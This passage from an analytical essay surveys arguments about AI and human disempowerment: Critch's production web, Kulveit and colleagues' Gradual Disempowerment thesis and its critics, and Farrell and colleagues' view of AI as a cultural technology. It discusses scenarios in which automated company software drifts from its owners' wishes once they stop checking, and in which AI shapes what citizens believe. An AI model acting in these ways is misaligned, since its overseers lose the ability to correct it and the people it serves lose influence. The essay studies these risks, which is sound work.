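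Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who still get there if one stops to look in a shop window and catches up, or if different people lead the way at different times. In the production web, competition keeps the process on course by eliminating slower producers. Critch advises against treating the process as an agent. This avoids a weakness in Stross's argument about cars, which relied on a whole industry behaving like a single paperclip maximiser. Scott Alexander's earlier "ascended economy" and Stross's fictional Economics 2.0 are similar ideas.

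Critch and Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that Kuipers used, later wrote *TASRA* (2023), which classifies large-scale harms from AI partly by who is responsible. The first type is "diffusion of responsibility", in which the technology has so many makers that none is uniquely accountable. Similarly, the tenant in *The Grapes of Wrath* who asks whom to shoot cannot find one person responsible.

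AI researchers who discussed Critch's story asked why the shareholders do so badly, since software that really served them would surely warn them before the oxygen ran out. Critch replied that the software would consult the board at first, but the board would tell it to consult less because consultation slows the company down. Every board would want the others to stop cutting consultation, but none would dare to stop first. One critic answered that software which drifts away from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking is misaligned, which would make the production web the ordinary alignment problem with more companies involved.

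The critics also doubted that competition would do much harm to decent companies. Suppose that one automated company spends 5% of its income on human welfare and reinvests the other 95%, while its rivals reinvest 99%. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the company will have grown nearly 6,900-fold by the time its rivals have grown 10,000-fold, so it will have lost less than a third of its size relative to them. The calculation leaves out war and theft, which could ruin the generous company much sooner, but it suggests that competition alone does not force companies to abandon people.

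Critch's story therefore seems to require either badly aligned software or a breakdown of law between companies or countries. He thought such a breakdown quite likely. In the same discussion, he estimated a 10% or greater chance that two or more cultures racing to give up control would cause human extinction this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

### When institutions no longer need people

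*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that companies and governments serve people largely because they need them. A later version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position* (2025).

A company needs staff, so it has to offer wages and conditions that people will accept. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so it has reasons to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to their complaints. Even ideas need people, because a belief that ruined everyone who held it would not spread far. If AI can do the work more cheaply, all these reasons weaken at once. The company no longer has to worry about strikes. The state can fund itself by taxing AI profits, so it has little reason to give its citizens a say.

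The losses also reinforce one another. People without wages have less money to spend on politics, and a government that depends on AI companies has less reason to regulate them. AI could also give that government great influence over what citizens read and believe, making it harder for them to organise. None of this requires an AI to seek power or disobey an order, so the paper argues that making each system do what its designers intend is not enough. It also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

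A reader commenting on Kulveit's later post *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* argued that a government that gets its revenue from skilled workers will pay for schools, roads and perhaps hospitals, but one that gets it from gold mines near a port can do without them. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which treats its citizens well despite its oil, perhaps because it was already a stable democracy before it found any. Another reader asked why rich countries support so many people who don't work. Part of the answer was that workers care about their parents and children. That explains why pensioners do well while their families have bargaining power, but it is less comforting if the whole family has lost that power.

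*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the most thorough objections. Wages may disappear, but people will still own the companies, the land and the computers, so they will receive the income from AI unless somebody lets AIs own property. If AIs do earn money, governments can tax it. People with money will also decide which films and ideas succeed, even if AIs produce them all. A few people will probably become extremely powerful, which is bad but different from humanity losing control.

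The critique then questions whether those few would lose their power in turn. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would number a few dozen. If alignment worked, each would have a truthful and extremely clever adviser to warn them that their rivalry was about to destroy them, and a group that small ought to be able to reach an agreement. The critique roughly guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It adds that a slow process gives people time to respond, and that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be an improvement, much as adults don't leave big decisions to a ten-year-old.

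Kulveit calls one common response to the argument the shell game, after the fairground trick with a pea under one of three cups. Someone who studies the economy expects the state to redistribute the money, someone who studies the state expects voters to hold it accountable, and someone who studies voters expects them to have enough money and good information. Each expert relies on a system that another expert is worried about. Kulveit's criticism works well against the suggestion that governments can simply tax AI, because it raises the question of whether they would be willing to.

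The objection about truthful advisers is harder to answer. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, expects that governments would keep the best models for themselves and would not let citizens have AIs capable of organising an effective protest. That is plausible, but it supports the critics' prediction that a small group would stay in charge. Another defence is that an obedient AI could still offer its owner a bad gamble, such as a more powerful successor with a 90% chance of being aligned, and an owner with rivals might accept. This defence is stronger because it shows how a leader could lose control despite having an honest adviser. It also makes the argument depend on misalignment again, as the critics said it would.

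Kulveit and colleagues make a strong case that most people could lose influence and a much weaker one that everyone could, though the difference may not matter much to most people.

Two papers from 2026 describe parts of the process. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use language models in practice, predicts an intermediate stage in which workers compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. If those teams are more efficient, their work will win even when it reflects human values less well. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes institutions that treat human judgement as an "expensive bottleneck". As they delegate more to AI, people get out of practice and their judgement worsens, which justifies delegating still more. Eventually people keep their votes but have little power. If this is right, waiting until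 the problem appears to deal with it is riskier than the critics suppose, because the people who would have to respond will have lost the skill.

Two other works give reasons to treat the claim more carefully. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing their influence and having no realistic way to regain it. Most accounts give more attention to the loss than to why it would be permanent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while human society declines. This is a gap in the scenarios because AI development depends on chip factories, power stations and paying customers, which a society in serious trouble might not keep supplying.

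Lawyers have also considered the argument. *How to Count AIs* proposes companies run by AIs and owned by people, and discusses the objection that these companies would speed up disempowerment. It answers that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies.

### AI as a market or a bureaucracy

Critch and Kulveit both assume that AI systems will act for themselves in the economy. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that this is the wrong way to see the large models behind today's chatbots. They group these models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and democracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered.

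They build on Hayek's account of prices, but stress how much a price leaves out. The price of coffee is a summary that leaves out nearly everything about the harvest except what buyers need. Government statistics and election results are summaries too. A language model does something similar with text, and can also rearrange what it has summarised. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is getting help from thousands of earlier job applicants and from the workers who rated the model's answers.

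Every such summary leaves something out, and the omissions can be dangerous. Central banks reduced the financial system to a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble behind the 2008 crisis was building. Market prices often leave out the damage from carbon emissions. Both omissions resemble that of the vase in the robot example. Farrell and colleagues worry that models, which work best on what is common in their training data, will make culture more uniform, but they also think models could reveal patterns that no individual would notice.

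They deny that large models are intelligent agents. Agents perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their beliefs about it as evidence comes in, and think up new goals. They argue that large models only sample likely sequences of words or images, and that making the models bigger won't change this. People imagine an agent behind the text because stories have taught them to think in terms of characters. People also imagine markets and states as agents, and the law even grants companies a kind of personhood.

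Stross and List find that companies behave like agents and conclude that they resemble AI. Farrell and colleagues reverse this usual comparison, arguing that AI resembles a bureaucracy and is therefore no more an agent than a bureaucracy is. But List argues that some organisations are agents. If he is right, a language model's likeness to a government department doesn't show that it lacks agency. A market is a better example for Farrell and colleagues' purpose, because it has no goal of its own and nobody gives it orders.

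Events have also made the argument harder to sustain. In a passage from August 2025 quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell granted that the models had improved but remarked that even Sam Altman was talking less about human-level AI. Altman has since announced the singularity, and developers have connected models to tools and let them work for hours at a time. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026) reports that systems in which one model directs several others were already in commercial use by 2025. These systems were far from reliable, and one study it describes examined 1,600 records of them at work and sorted their failures into 14 kinds. But like Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, a system can fail often and still be an agent by the textbook definition that Kuipers uses.

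In *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". They may be right in the narrow sense that the models aren't self-motivated, since today's agents mostly get their goals from the people who use them. That isn't very reassuring, because an employee who works only towards the goals he is given can still do a lot of damage. The 2025 article's stronger claim, that AI systems were very far from being able to find things out for themselves, now looks weak given what AI has since done in mathematics.

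The article's practical advice, which doesn't depend on that dispute, is that researchers should ask who will gain and lose from AI, and who can organise to change the result. Print eventually brought libel laws, editors and peer review, and markets brought deposit insurance and financial regulators, but people had to fight for these, often against whoever profited from the new technology. For AI, Farrell and colleagues point to the old conflict between people who produce information and companies that distribute it, which becomes sharper when a few firms own the models.

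### Four ways to mend a news feed

To see how these approaches differ, suppose that a social network uses software to choose what its users see and rewards the software for clicks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who discuss Facebook's feed, would look for a better reward, because clicks are easy to count but a poor guide to what users, or even Facebook, want in the long run. They use the comparison with organisations as a source of designs, which requires only a modest likeness between software and an employee.

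Critch would point out that a network with a kinder feed may lose users to one without it, so the remedy would have to cover the whole industry, through rules or agreements that make competition less fierce. Kulveit and colleagues would ask what makes the network serve its users, and would note that advertisers pay to reach them only while they have wages to spend. Both treat companies more as the place where AI will do its harm than as a model of AI. They therefore have to show that the process they describe would really happen, which is harder than finding a useful analogy.

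Farrell and colleagues would ask who owns the software rather than what goals it has. That is a good question about a news feed, but it leaves more out when the software can negotiate its own contracts.

The proposals are mostly compatible, but they share a weakness that follows from Kulveit's argument. A robot that learns how to behave from law and custom will behave only as well as that law and custom require, and people can win new regulations only while somebody needs their votes or their work. Both proposals are therefore much easier to put in place before AI has taken over most jobs.
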